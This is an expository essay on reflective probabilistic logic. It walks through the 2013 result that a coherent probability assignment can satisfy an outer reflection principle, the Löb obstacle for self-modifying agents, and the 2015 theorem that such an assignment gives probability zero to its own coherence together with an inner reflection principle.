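# Why a reflective probabilistic logic cannot give positive probability to its own coherence together with its own reflection principle

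## The 2013 result: probabilities for sentences about those same probabilities

A reflective probabilistic logic assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about those probabilities. The 2015 Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum post *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* considers assignments that are coherent and satisfy an outer reflection principle, which makes their probabilities for statements about their own values accurate to within any margin of error. It proves that any such assignment gives probability zero to the joint claim that it is coherent and that it obeys a reflection principle written inside the language. An assignment can still give probability 1 to its own coherence alone.

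The background to this theorem is a result from March 2013. Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, brought the idea to a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI, and developed it there with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Their paper is *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced the result as a loophole in a famous theorem of Alfred Tarski. According to Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), the group spent the week proving that one version after another could not work, and found a working version a day after the workshop was supposed to end.

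### Tarski's obstacle

Tarski's theorem is about languages that can describe their own sentences. Any language with basic arithmetic can do this, because we can number its sentences and use statements about the numbers as statements about the sentences. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) states the theorem as the claim that, for any structure satisfying the axioms of Peano arithmetic, no formula True(x) of the language holds of exactly the code numbers of the sentences true in that structure.

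The reason is the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", which can be built using the diagonal lemma. For any formula F(x), the lemma gives a sentence G such that the theory proves G ↔ F(G), where F(G) abbreviates F applied to the code of G. To construct G, let d(n) be the code of the sentence obtained by substituting the number n for the variable in the formula with code n. An algorithm computes d, so arithmetic can express it. Let m be the code of the formula F(d(x)). Substituting m for x gives the sentence F(d(m)), and d(m) is by definition the code of that sentence, so F(d(m)) is the required G. If F(x) is "not True(x)", then G is equivalent to "G is not true". A truth predicate would also have to make G equivalent to "G is true", which is a contradiction.

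The 2013 paper mentions two standard responses. The first stacks languages in a hierarchy, each with a truth predicate only for those below it, and the second leaves some sentences neither true nor false. The excerpt that MIRI published criticizes the second because the language has no predicate to test whether a sentence is undefined, and because undefined values spread well beyond the pathological cases, to a great many properties of interest. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, objects to the hierarchy because ordinary talk of chance or belief does not come in numbered levels. She also adapts an example of Hilary Greaves's in which self-reference arises without any logical trickery. Alice cannot hide how confident she is, and her insecure boss will promote her if and only if her degree of belief in "Alice will get the promotion" is below one half, so whether that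 sentence is true depends on her own belief in it.

Christiano and his co-authors proposed a third approach, which keeps one language and replaces the truth predicate with a probability function. Sentences like the liar then receive probabilities between 0 and 1.

### P and Pr

Fix a base theory T, say Peano arithmetic or set theory, and add to its language a new function symbol Pr. A model of T is a structure that interprets every symbol of the enlarged language and makes all the axioms of T true, so that each sentence is either true or false in it. Spread a total weight of 1 over the models by some probability measure μ. An assignment P of numbers to sentences is coherent if, for some such μ and every sentence φ,

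P(φ) = μ({M : φ is true in M}).

Theorems of T then get probability 1, refutable sentences get 0, and P(φ) is always the sum of P(φ and ψ) and P(φ and not ψ). These rules, together with the requirement that equivalent sentences get equal values, are also enough for coherence. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains how to recover the measure from them. The procedure goes through a list of all sentences. Whenever earlier choices leave a sentence open, it adds either the sentence, with its conditional probability under P given those choices, or its negation. The result is a complete theory, which has a model, and the probability that this theory contains φ is P(φ). The draft had omitted the requirement about equivalent sentences, and readers of the walkthrough found that they needed it. Mercier and colleagues prove the correspondence in both directions for arithmetic,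 treating models that agree on every sentence as the same.

P is the actual function from sentences to real numbers, described from outside the language. Pr is a symbol inside the language, and different models can interpret it differently. Coherence alone does not connect the two, since a coherent P can assign probability 1 to φ and probability 0 to the sentence "Pr(φ) = 1". Making Pr represent P requires a further principle, and the difficulty is finding one that the diagonal lemma does not refute.

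### The outer reflection principle

Applying the diagonal lemma to "Pr(x) < 0.3" gives a sentence G such that T proves G ↔ Pr(G) < 0.3. Informally, G means "you give this sentence a probability below 30%".

The natural first requirement is that P give probability 1 to "Pr(φ) < a" whenever P(φ) < a, and to "Pr(φ) ≥ a" whenever P(φ) ≥ a. No coherent P can meet this requirement for G. If P(G) is below 0.3, then "Pr(G) < 0.3" has probability 1, and since G is equivalent to it, P(G) = 1. If P(G) is 0.3 or more, then "Pr(G) ≥ 0.3" has probability 1, so P(G) = 0. Campbell-Moore states the same conflict for the rule that if φ has probability x, then "φ has probability x" has probability 1, which she calls seemingly harmless.

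A contradiction can arise even without probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) takes a minimal axiom system in which whatever is provable also provably has probability 1, and adds the axiom that if φ has probability 1, then so does "φ has probability 1". Let λ be equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1". If λ had probability 1, then "λ has probability 1" would too. That sentence is equivalent to the negation of λ, so λ and its negation would both have probability 1, which is impossible. Hence λ does not have probability 1. But this conclusion is equivalent to λ, so λ is provable and must have probability 1, which is a contradiction.

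The 2013 paper weakens the demand by a hair. Its outer reflection principle is that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1.

The reflection principle uses only open intervals, so P must assign probability 1 to Pr(φ) being within any given margin of P(φ), but not to Pr(φ) being exactly P(φ). Consider G, which is equivalent to "Pr(G) < 0.3". If P(G) were above 0.3, then "Pr(G) > 0.3" would have probability 1 and P(G) would be 0. If P(G) were below 0.3, then "Pr(G) < 0.3" would have probability 1 and P(G) would be 1. So P(G) = 0.3. The principle then gives probability 1 to "0.2999 < Pr(G) < 0.3001" and to every tighter open interval around 0.3, but no such interval determines whether Pr(G) is below 0.3, so no contradiction follows. The sentence "Pr(G) < 0.3" has probability 0.3, the same as G. In models with 30% of the weight, Pr(G)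 is a tiny bit under 0.3, and in the remaining 70% it is 0.3 or a tiny bit over.

Later work gets the same value from a different starting point. A logical inductor is a computable process that revises its probabilities for sentences each day. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) shows that a logical inductor's probabilities for sentences of the form "today's probability of this sentence is below p" converge to p.

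The principle has a contrapositive that will matter as much as the principle itself:

if P("a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b") > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

To derive it, suppose P(φ) lies outside the closed interval, say below a. Then –1 < P(φ) < a, so "–1 < Pr(φ) < a" has probability 1, and the models in which Pr(φ) is at least a have total probability 0. The same argument applies if P(φ) is above b. So any statement of this closed form that has positive probability is true. In the example, "0.3 ≤ Pr(G) ≤ 1" has probability 0.7, and P(G) is at least 0.3.

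The contrapositive also answers an objection raised within days of the announcement. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post worried that the principle runs in only one direction. Tarski's condition on truth runs in both, from φ to "φ is true" and back, and theories that keep only the first direction tend to count too many sentences as true. The commenter asked what would stop P from satisfying the principle trivially by giving probability 1 to every sentence "a < Pr(φ) < b". Christiano replied that coherence prevents this, because "Pr(φ) < a" and "Pr(φ) > a" cannot both have probability 1. He added that the contrapositive is the missing direction, except that it has ≤ where the principle has <. He would have preferred exact statements but could live without them, because as a programmer he never relies on exact comparisons of floating-point numbers.

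Another commenter asked whether the principle could be improved. The two obvious improvements both fail. Using closed intervals in the principle would bring back the contradiction on G, because P(G) = 0.3 would imply that "0.3 ≤ Pr(G) ≤ 1" has probability 1, and so that P(G) = 0. The exact converse for open intervals fails on the sentence H from the walkthrough, which is equivalent to "Pr(H) < 1". If P(H) were below 1, outer reflection would give "Pr(H) < 1" probability 1, which would make P(H) = 1. So P(H) is 1, and P unavoidably gives probability 1 to "Pr(H) < 1", which is false of P, though the error is infinitely small.

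### Why such an assignment exists

So far the argument shows only that G causes no contradiction. There are infinitely many other self-referential sentences, and the same P has to work for all of them. The existence proof handles them all at once with a fixed-point theorem from topology.

Let A be the set of all coherent assignments for the enlarged language. Each assignment is a point in an infinite-dimensional cube, with one coordinate between 0 and 1 for every sentence. A is not empty, because T is consistent and so has a model, and putting all the weight on that model gives a coherent assignment. A is convex, because mixing two coherent assignments in the proportions t and 1 – t amounts to mixing their measures over models, which gives another measure. A is also compact, because the cube is compact and the conditions for coherence are equations that each involve finitely many coordinates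 and so still hold in the limit.

Next, for each P in A, let f(P) be the set of all coherent assignments Q that give probability 1 to every sentence "a < Pr(φ) < b" for which a < P(φ) < b holds. Together these sentences describe P to any desired precision, so f(P) contains the assignments that describe P correctly, whether or not they describe themselves correctly. If P belongs to f(P), then P describes itself correctly, which is exactly the outer reflection principle.

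Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a point if every f(P) is non-empty and convex and f has a closed graph. Each f(P) is non-empty because T has no axioms about Pr, so any finite part of the list is true in some model of T with suitable rational values for Pr, and the compactness theorem then gives one model for the whole list. Each f(P) is convex because a mixture of assignments that give a sentence probability 1 also gives it probability 1. To show that the graph is closed, suppose that P₁, P₂, … converge to P, that Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q, and that each Qₙ lies in f(Pₙ). If a < P(φ) < b, then a < Pₙ(φ) < b for all large enough n, so those Qₙ give "a < Pr(φ) < b" probability 1, and so does their limit Q. This step needs strict inequalities. With closed intervals, P(φ) could equal a while every Pₙ(φ) lay just below it, and we could not conclude that Q gives "a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b" probability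 1.

Plotting Q(G) against P(G) illustrates the theorem. If P(G) is 0.2, every Q in f(P) gives "Pr(G) < 0.3" probability 1, so Q(G) = 1. If P(G) is 0.8, every Q in f(P) has Q(G) = 0. A function that jumped straight from 1 to 0 would never meet the diagonal line Q(G) = P(G). But when P(G) is exactly 0.3, f(P) contains assignments with every value of Q(G) from 0 to 1, so the graph has a vertical segment there, which the diagonal crosses at 0.3.

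Readers who checked the proof noticed that the first draft stated the theorem only for sentences without Pr, which made it trivial. The proof already covered the full language, and the authors corrected the statement. Readers also noted that Kakutani's theorem covers only finitely many dimensions, so the argument requires one of its standard infinite-dimensional extensions.

The theorem shows that a fixed point exists but gives no way of finding it. No proof could provide an algorithm, because no coherent assignment over arithmetic is computable, whether or not it is reflective. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, a later post reporting joint work with Sam Eisenstat, gives a quick argument for this. Suppose a program could compute P(φ) to any precision. We could run it on any φ until its approximation ruled out either 0 or 1. A provable sentence has probability 1, so the program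 could only rule out 0, and for a refutable sentence it could only rule out 1. The program would therefore separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do. The post instead constructs a reflective assignment that is computable in the limit, meaning that a procedure produces guesses for each sentence that eventually converge to the right value. Mercier and colleagues, who prove the same barrier for coherent assignments in general, consider limit computability a poor substitute because one never learns at any finite stage how close the current guess is. That seems fair if the aim is a usable reasoner, though existence is enough for an answer to Tarski.

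### Infinitesimals

The tiny errors in the example of G can be taken literally, as another sentence shows. Let Z be equivalent to "Pr(Z) = 0". If P(Z) were positive, there would be a rational number c between 0 and P(Z), and outer reflection would give probability 1 to "Pr(Z) > c". Then "Pr(Z) = 0" would have probability 0, and so would Z, which is a contradiction. Hence P(Z) = 0, so in models carrying all the weight Z is false and Pr(Z) is not zero. Outer reflection also gives probability 1 to "–1/n < Pr(Z) < 1/n" for every positive whole number n. Since there are only countably many of these sentences, they all hold together in models carrying all the weight. In these models, Pr(Z) is therefore an infinitesimal, meaning that it differs from zero but is smaller in size than 1/n for every ordinary positive whole number n.

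The ordinary real numbers contain no infinitesimals, so P puts its whole weight on nonstandard models, which satisfy all the axioms of T but contain extra numbers. These include extra whole numbers, because a whole number larger than the reciprocal of an infinitesimal exceeds 1, 2, 3 and all the rest. Mercier and colleagues show that no arithmetical formula can define an assignment with weight only on models whose whole numbers are the standard ones. Such an assignment gives every sentence of pure arithmetic probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and Tarski's theorem shows that no arithmetical formula can do this.

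P also cannot give positive probability to any single model. Christiano guessed this in the discussion, and a commenter sketched a proof. For any sentence S with positive probability and a rational p close to half of P(S), the diagonal lemma gives a sentence S′ equivalent to "S, and Pr(S and S′) < p". By the reasoning used for G, P(S and S′) must be exactly p, so S′ splits the probability of S roughly in half. Repeating the split shrinks the probability of any complete description of a model towards zero.

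In a set of these models with total probability 1, Pr(φ) differs from P(φ) by at most an infinitesimal for every φ at once. Rounding each value of Pr to the nearest ordinary real number therefore gives P.

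## What the 2013 assignment does not believe about itself, and why more was wanted

An assignment can give probability 1 to every instance of a general statement and probability 0 to the statement itself. For example, for each particular number n, T proves that n does not code a proof of a contradiction, because checking n is a finite computation. The generalization, that no number codes such a proof, is the statement that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent T cannot prove it. So T together with the axiom "T is inconsistent" has models. In these models a nonstandard number codes the supposed proof of a contradiction, so the general statement is false even though it holds for every ordinary number. Running the 2013 existence proof with this enlarged theory as the base gives a coherent assignment that satisfies outer reflection and assigns probability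 1 to every instance but 0 to the general statement.

In addition, each sentence that the outer reflection principle makes certain is about one φ and one interval. None of them is the general statement that Pr is reliable about itself.

### The inner reflection principle

The obvious way to say this inside the language is to rewrite the outer principle with Pr in place of P. The result is the inner reflection principle, I:

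for all sentences φ and all rationals a and b, if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1.

I is a single sentence of the language. It quantifies over the codes of sentences and uses an arithmetical function that computes the code of "a < Pr(φ) < b" from a, b and the code of φ.

The substitution makes I stronger than the outer principle. Suppose P(φ) is exactly 0.3 and that in some model Pr(φ) is 0.3 minus an infinitesimal. The outer principle does not apply to the open interval from 0 to 0.3, because P(φ) is not inside it. But in the model Pr(φ) is inside it, so I requires Pr to give probability exactly 1 to "0 < Pr(φ) < 0.3".

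Outer reflection provides something close to I. If a < P(φ) < b, applying the principle twice shows that, for any threshold below 1, such as 0.999 or 0.999999, P gives probability 1 to the claim that Pr assigns "a < Pr(φ) < b" a probability above that threshold, whereas I requires that Pr assign it exactly 1.

According to the walkthrough of the 2013 paper, the paper already recognised that a P satisfying the outer principle need not "know" that it does, and that a contradiction follows if P gives probability 1 to the general statement of its own reflective consistency. The paper left open whether a weaker principle could capture the interesting behaviour of reflection while being both true of P and asserted by P.

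Christiano went further in the online discussion of the draft. He wrote, without proof, that each instance of the reflection principle is true and has probability 1, and that the universal statement is also true but P gives it probability 0. Another participant clarified that the instances he meant are the sentences "a < Pr(φ) < b" for the intervals that contain P(φ). The conditional sentences that make up I are different because they have Pr on both sides, and P must give at least one of them probability below 1. The participant concluded that some true statements about P become false, with probability 0, once Pr replaces P.

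### The Löb obstacle

Researchers at MIRI wanted a general statement because of a problem that arises when an AI system builds a successor or rewrites its own code. The system cannot predict everything a smarter successor would do, since otherwise the successor would not be smarter. According to the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, it has to approve the successor on general grounds, because the successor reasons much as the system does, this way of reasoning is sound, and so the successor's conclusions will be sound too. Certainty about particular sentences is little help, because the system does not know which sentences the successor will prove.

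Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show how this argument fails in formal logic. Their agent takes a default action unless an untrusted component supplies a proof, in the theory T, that an alternative has at least as much expected utility. Anyone who believes the theorems of T can see that this design is safe, because the agent either takes the default or takes an action that T proves is at least as good.

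Now suppose the agent considers a rewrite that would leave it with the same design and the same T. By inspecting the new source code, it can prove in T that the new version will either take its default action or have a proof in T that its chosen action is at least as good. To complete the argument, it must get from "T proves that the action is at least as good" to "the action is at least as good". For this it needs T to prove, for each property φ,

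for every n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n).

If φ(n) is the false statement 0 = 1, this means that T proves no contradiction, which a consistent T cannot prove. By the stronger Löb's theorem, after which the obstacle is named, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T already proves φ. The agent could therefore trust its successor's proofs in general only if T already proved that every possible action is at least as good as the new default, which would make the default the worst policy available.

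The same difficulty affects an agent's trust in its own past work. *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a MIRI workshop in the summer of 2015, describes an agent that proves a difficult theorem and writes it in a notebook to save memory. A week later the question comes up again and the agent finds the entry. It can conclude that it once proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true.

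Logicians can get around the obstacle by giving the successor a weaker theory. The sequence of theories starts with T₀ = ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and each later theory adds the axioms that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and has to stop. Fallenstein and Soares find an earlier result of Fallenstein's more promising. It gives an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each theory proves that the next one's theorems are true, though only for theorems of a restricted form, such as that some computable condition holds at every time step. This allows rewriting to go on indefinitely.

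Probabilities seemed to offer a way to keep the same strength throughout. Yudkowsky presented the 2013 theorem in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* as a new approach to the Löb problem, but he warned that the obstacle was not yet resolved. Resolving it would take a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it. Two years later, *Vingean Reflection* still reported no known result on whether Christiano's logic overcomes the obstacle.

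The inner principle matters for this project because an agent that reasons with P can use only what P itself makes probable. The outer principle guarantees that P describes itself accurately, but that guarantee lies outside the system. If P gave I a high probability, the agent could use its own reliability as a premise, including when reasoning about a successor whose probabilities come from the same logic.

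### The procrastination paradox

Too much self-trust causes another problem. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose only goal is that someone press a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same source code. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Because it trusts its proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed in both cases and that it is safe to wait. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

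The argument uses the kind of trust that, by Löb's theorem, a consistent theory cannot have. An agent that uses plain ZFC cannot complete the argument, so it presses the button by default. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that ZFC avoids the paradox because of the Löb obstacle, and that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* presents the same dilemma as a choice between strong remedies, which are inconsistent, and weaker ones, which can lead to endless delay.

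Fallenstein showed in 2014 that an agent using Christiano's logic procrastinates over pressing a button in almost the same way as agents that rely on proofs. This result is separate from the contradiction in the 2013 paper, which limits the probabilities P can assign to statements about itself. The button example shows that a system can be consistent, trust its successors and still act badly.

### Reflective oracles

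By early 2015 the same group had a simpler setting for questions of this kind. A reflective oracle answers programs' questions about the outputs of other randomised programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. jessicata (2015), in *Forum Digest*, gives the typical question as whether a program returns 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

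The oracle's random answers prevent paradox. A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself returns 1 with probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always return 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always return 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the only case in which the oracle may randomise.

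Fallenstein (2015), in *Multibit reflective oracles*, proved that such oracles exist by using the fixed-point method of the 2013 theorem with oracles in place of probability assignments. If a program runs forever without producing output, the oracle acts as if there were an output, with probabilities that the definition only partly determines.

Reflective oracles also reproduce the procrastination paradox, and the reason is easier to see than in the logic. In an endless line of agents numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, let bᵢ be the oracle's probability that agent i or a later one presses the button. Agent i must press if bᵢ₊₁ is below 1, and may choose either way if bᵢ₊₁ is 1. If some bᵢ were below 1, bᵢ₊₁ would be too, since a press by a later agent counts towards both. Agent i would then have to press, which would make bᵢ equal to 1, a contradiction. So every bᵢ is 1, and no agent has to press.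 Even if none ever does, the oracle's predictions remain consistent with one another, each supported by the next.

Commenters on this version doubted that it revealed a real problem. One pointed out that the argument is a recursion with no base case, and that somebody would press the button in a finite universe or under any rule that ends the chain of successors. Another found it hard to take seriously because infinite situations seem unlikely and many systems of reasoning fail in them. The best case this second commenter gave for the puzzle, crediting Soares, was that people see at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it, so a formal theory that lacks this conclusion has not captured how people reason about infinite cases.

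Someone replying to this commenter agreed that the trouble comes from passing the task on forever, and suggested that discounting would probably cure it. If a press t steps from now is worth 0.9ᵗ, then pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.9. The person replying was unsure that we should want such preferences, since they imply that a civilisation that dies after some finite time is almost as good as one that lasts forever. The doubts seem reasonable about the button, but they do not help with sentences such as G, which cause trouble without any infinite line of agents.

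### Conditioning on the principle

The 2015 post on the coherence theorem grew out of a plan to combine the two lines of work. According to the post, its author had been working with Christiano and Fallenstein on a probabilistic logic that could reason about reflective oracles, and through them about itself. The hope was that this logic would indirectly give its own reflection principle positive probability, and that repeated conditioning would then increase its power to reason about itself.

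To condition on a sentence E is to discard all the models in which E is false and rescale the weight of the rest to 1. The new probability of φ is

P(φ given E) = P(φ and E) / P(E).

Suppose E is the reflection principle and P(E) = 0.01. Conditioning on E raises its probability to 1. The new probability of any sentence φ is P(φ and E)/P(E), which is at most P(φ)/0.01, or a hundred times the old one. A sentence that had one chance in a million now has at most one in ten thousand. Sentences with probability 1 or 0 keep it, so every theorem of T remains certain. A smaller P(E) gives a looser bound, but conditioning raises any positive P(E) to 1.

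Conditioning once would not be enough. Before conditioning, outer reflection makes P give probability 1 to "0.009 < Pr(E) < 0.011". The new assignment still gives that statement probability 1, but it now gives E probability 1 as well. Pr therefore still describes the old assignment, and the new one violates outer reflection. This is presumably why the plan was to condition repeatedly.

Conditioning on E means dividing by P(E), which is impossible if P(E) is 0. The 2013 paper had ruled out probability 1 for the principle, but the plan needed only a probability above 0. Christiano's remark in the 2013 discussion, if correct, ruled out any positive probability, but he gave no proof there.

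## The 2015 theorem and its proof

The 2015 post supplied a proof for the case in which the inner reflection principle comes together with self-coherence. Let C be the sentence of the language stating that Pr is coherent and gives probability 1 to the theorems of T, and let I be the inner reflection principle, as before. The theorem is:

if P is coherent and satisfies the outer reflection principle, then P(C and I) = 0.

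### What C states

Coherence is defined using a measure over models, which the language of arithmetic cannot express directly. C can instead state that Pr obeys the rules that are enough for coherence, namely the rules for theorems of T, refutable sentences, sums and provably equivalent sentences. C also states that every value of Pr lies between 0 and 1.

The condition that values lie between 0 and 1 is necessary, because an assignment that puts weight 2 on one model and –1 on another obeys all the other rules. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* notes that the 2013 draft did not show that its axioms keep values in this range.

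### The proof

The compact form of the post's argument needs only one self-referential sentence, the H from the discussion of the outer principle, for which T proves H ↔ Pr(H) < 1. Informally, H means "this sentence is not certain".

Half of the proof takes place inside T. Assume C and I, and suppose that Pr(H) < 1. By C, Pr(H) is not negative, so –1 < Pr(H) < 1. Applying I to H with a = –1 and b = 1 gives

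Pr("–1 < Pr(H) < 1") = 1.

But T proves that "–1 < Pr(H) < 1" implies H. By C, any sentence that follows from a sentence with probability 1 also has probability 1, so Pr(H) = 1. This contradicts the assumption that Pr(H) < 1. So C and I together imply Pr(H) = 1, which means H is false.

For this argument to work, T must prove the equivalence for H and also prove that T proves it, because C constrains Pr only through what T proves. T does prove that it proves the equivalence, since a proof is a finite object that arithmetic can check. The Löb obstacle concerns the opposite step, from "T proves φ" to φ, which the argument does not use.

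The other half of the proof is an argument about P from outside T. Let c = P(C and I), and suppose c > 0. T proves that C and I together imply the negation of H, so P(H) ≤ 1 – c < 1. Outer reflection then gives "–1 < Pr(H) < 1" probability 1. This sentence implies H, so P(H) = 1, which contradicts P(H) < 1. Therefore c = 0.

Suppose, for example, that c = 0.01.

| Step | What it relies on |
|---|---|
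| C and I both hold in models with 1% of the weight. | The supposition to be refuted |
| In those models Pr(H) = 1, so H is false. | C, and I applied to H |
| P(H) is at most 0.99. | Coherence of P |
| "–1 < Pr(H) < 0.995" has probability 1. | Outer reflection |
| H has probability 1. | Coherence of P |

The fourth row already contains the conflict. Outer reflection puts Pr(H) below 0.995 in models carrying all the weight, but Pr(H) is supposed to be 1 in models carrying 1% of it. Making c smaller does not remove the conflict, because even if c were one in a billion, P(H) would be less than 1 and outer reflection would still apply with a rational number between P(H) and 1.

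The bound on P(C and I) depends on the threshold in H, which is 1. The earlier sentence G, equivalent to "Pr(G) < 0.3", has probability 0.3. The argument inside T also works for G and shows that C and I imply that G is false. Since G is false with probability 0.7, this shows only that P(C and I) is at most 0.7. A threshold of 0.9 lowers the bound to 0.1, a threshold of 0.99 lowers it to 0.01, and a threshold of 1 lowers it to 0.

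### Certainty as a special case

If c = 1, then P is certain of both C and I. H then has probability 0, so outer reflection makes "Pr(H) < 1" certain and H must have probability 1, which is a contradiction. The 2013 paper had found the same kind of contradiction, and the post presents its theorem as a generalization of that impossibility result.

The sentence H had also come up in the 2013 online discussion. A commenter wrote it with the interval from –1 to 1, derived that it has probability 1, and worried that the system could then prove H's negation, which would be a theorem with probability 0. Christiano replied that we can prove from outside that P(H) = 1, but the system cannot. Another participant explained that the worry would be justified only if the system could prove the instance of I for H: "if –1 < Pr(H) < 1, then Pr gives that statement probability 1". From this instance it could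 derive Pr(H) = 1 and refute H. Since P gives H probability 1, the instance cannot be a theorem.

The 2015 proof uses the same instance of I and no other. So the theorem holds even for a much weaker claim than C and I together, namely that Pr is coherent and obeys inner reflection for the single sentence H.

### Doubting coherence does not help

The theorem leaves open whether P could assign I positive probability if it assigned C probability less than 1. The proof uses C to get from certainty of "–1 < Pr(H) < 1" to certainty of H, and this step could fail if Pr were incoherent. An argument that goes beyond the post uses a different sentence to rule out positive probability for I in this case as well.

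Suppose P(I) = 0.01. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence K equivalent to "I, and Pr(K) < 0.005". By the reasoning used for G, P(K) is exactly 0.005.

The models in which K is true have total weight 0.005. Let B be the sentence "−1 < Pr(K) < 0.005". I is true in all of these models, and B is true in all but a set of weight zero. Where both are true, I implies that Pr(B) is exactly 1. The sentence "Pr(B) = 1" therefore has positive probability, so P(B) = 1 by the contrapositive of outer reflection. But if B is certain, K has the same probability as I, which is 0.01, and this contradicts the result just shown that K has probability 0.005.

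The same argument works for any other positive value of P(I), with a positive rational number below that value in place of 0.005. Every coherent P that satisfies outer reflection therefore gives I probability 0, whatever probability it gives C. Christiano was right when he remarked in 2013, without proof, that the universal statement has probability 0.

### Certainty of coherence alone

The post states two companion results in footnotes without proofs, so the arguments for them below are reconstructions. They require T to have a standard model, meaning one whose whole numbers are just 0, 1, 2 and so on. If T is set theory, the model must also contain the real numbers that serve as values of Pr. If T is arithmetic, "Pr(φ) < q" can be a relation between sentences and rational numbers, so the model need not contain real numbers.

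According to the footnote on coherence, some coherent P satisfies outer reflection and also gives C probability 1. We can prove this by repeating the 2013 existence proof using only coherent assignments that give C probability 1. These assignments still form a convex, compact set, because the extra condition only fixes one coordinate. We also restrict f(P), the set of assignments that describe P correctly, to members of this smaller set. Each f(P) is still convex, and the graph of f is still closed.

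Only the proof that f(P) is non-empty has to change. The 2013 argument did not require Pr as a whole to be coherent, but here C must also be true. Interpreting Pr as P in a standard model of T makes every sentence "a < Pr(φ) < b" true whenever a < P(φ) < b. C is also true in this model, because P is coherent and, in a standard model, "all sentences" means all actual sentences and "T proves φ" holds exactly when T proves φ. The assignment that puts all its weight on this model therefore belongs to f(P).

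The same construction, applied to any coherent assignment, shows that the restricted set is nonempty. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives a P in f(P). This P satisfies outer reflection, and P(C) = 1.

If T proved a contradiction, C would require Pr to give it both probability 1 and probability 0. So C implies that T is consistent, and such a P gives probability 1 to "T is consistent", which T cannot prove. Gödel's theorem allows this because it limits what T proves, and P can also give probability 1 to sentences that T does not prove.

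The argument needs some assumption about T. If the base theory is the one from the earlier example, which includes the axiom "T is inconsistent", then it proves its own inconsistency. It therefore refutes C, and every coherent assignment over it gives C probability 0.

Under the 2015 theorem, P assigns probability zero to the conjunction of C and I, and the argument with K shows that this is because of I. P can still be completely certain of C, as the footnote shows, at least for base theories with a standard model. People often shorten the theorem to the claim that a reflective probabilistic logic cannot be confident of its own coherence, which is wrong for at least those theories. The post's title makes this mistake easy, since a reader can take its "and" to join two separate impossibilities.

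If P(C) = 1, then Pr(H) is infinitesimally less than 1 in a set of models with probability 1. Pr is coherent in these models, so it gives the sentence "–1 < Pr(H) < 1" the same probability as H. But the reflection principle I requires that probability to be exactly 1, so I fails in these models.

This failure gives us little reason to doubt P as a description of itself. If we read Pr as P, the inner principle becomes the outer principle, which is true.

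### Certainty of both, without outer reflection

According to the post's other footnote, a coherent assignment can give probability 1 to its own coherence and satisfy the inner principle if it does not have to satisfy the outer one. The construction starts with a coherent assignment P* that satisfies outer reflection, as in the 2013 theorem. Take a standard model of T, interpret Pr in it as P*, and call the result M. Then let P(φ) be 1 if φ is true in M and 0 if it is false.

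P is coherent because it puts all its weight on the single model M. In M, Pr denotes P*. C is true in M because P* is coherent, and I is true in M because P* satisfies outer reflection. So P(C and I) = 1.

In M, however, the symbol Pr describes P* rather than P. P*(H) = 1, so Pr(H) = 1 in M and H is false. P therefore gives H probability 0 but gives "Pr(H) = 1" probability 1. Similarly, P*(G) = 0.3, so Pr(G) = 0.3 in M, and G is false because it requires Pr(G) to be less than 0.3. P therefore gives G probability 0 but gives "Pr(G) = 0.3" probability 1.

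P thus assigns probability 1 to the statement that P* is coherent and describes itself accurately, but it assigns no comparable probability to the same statement about P. The probabilities in P* don't carry over to P either, since the two assignments disagree completely about H. This is not self-trust, even though the sentence that receives probability 1 was meant to express it.

The model M also shows that C and I do not contradict each other. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* makes a similar distinction about its axiom that if φ has probability 1, then so does "φ has probability 1". Adding this axiom to the paper's basic system leads to a contradiction, but the paper notes that the basic system could still have models in which every instance of the axiom happens to be true.

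The 2022 axiom is different from I, since it fails in M and I holds there. In M, Pr(H) is 1, but Pr gives "Pr(H) = 1" probability 0, because P* gives H probability 1. I applies only to open intervals, so from Pr(H) = 1 it yields certainty that Pr(H) lies between 0.999 and 1.001, for example, but never that Pr(H) is exactly 1.

### Why conditioning cannot start

With P(C and I) = 0, the conditioning planned before the post is impossible.

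Conditioning on something else first does not help either. If E is any sentence with positive probability, then

P(C and I given E) = P(C and I and E) / P(E) = 0,

because the numerator cannot exceed P(C and I). The new assignment may no longer satisfy outer reflection, so the theorem may not apply to it, but the zero remains. Any number of further rounds of conditioning leaves it unchanged.

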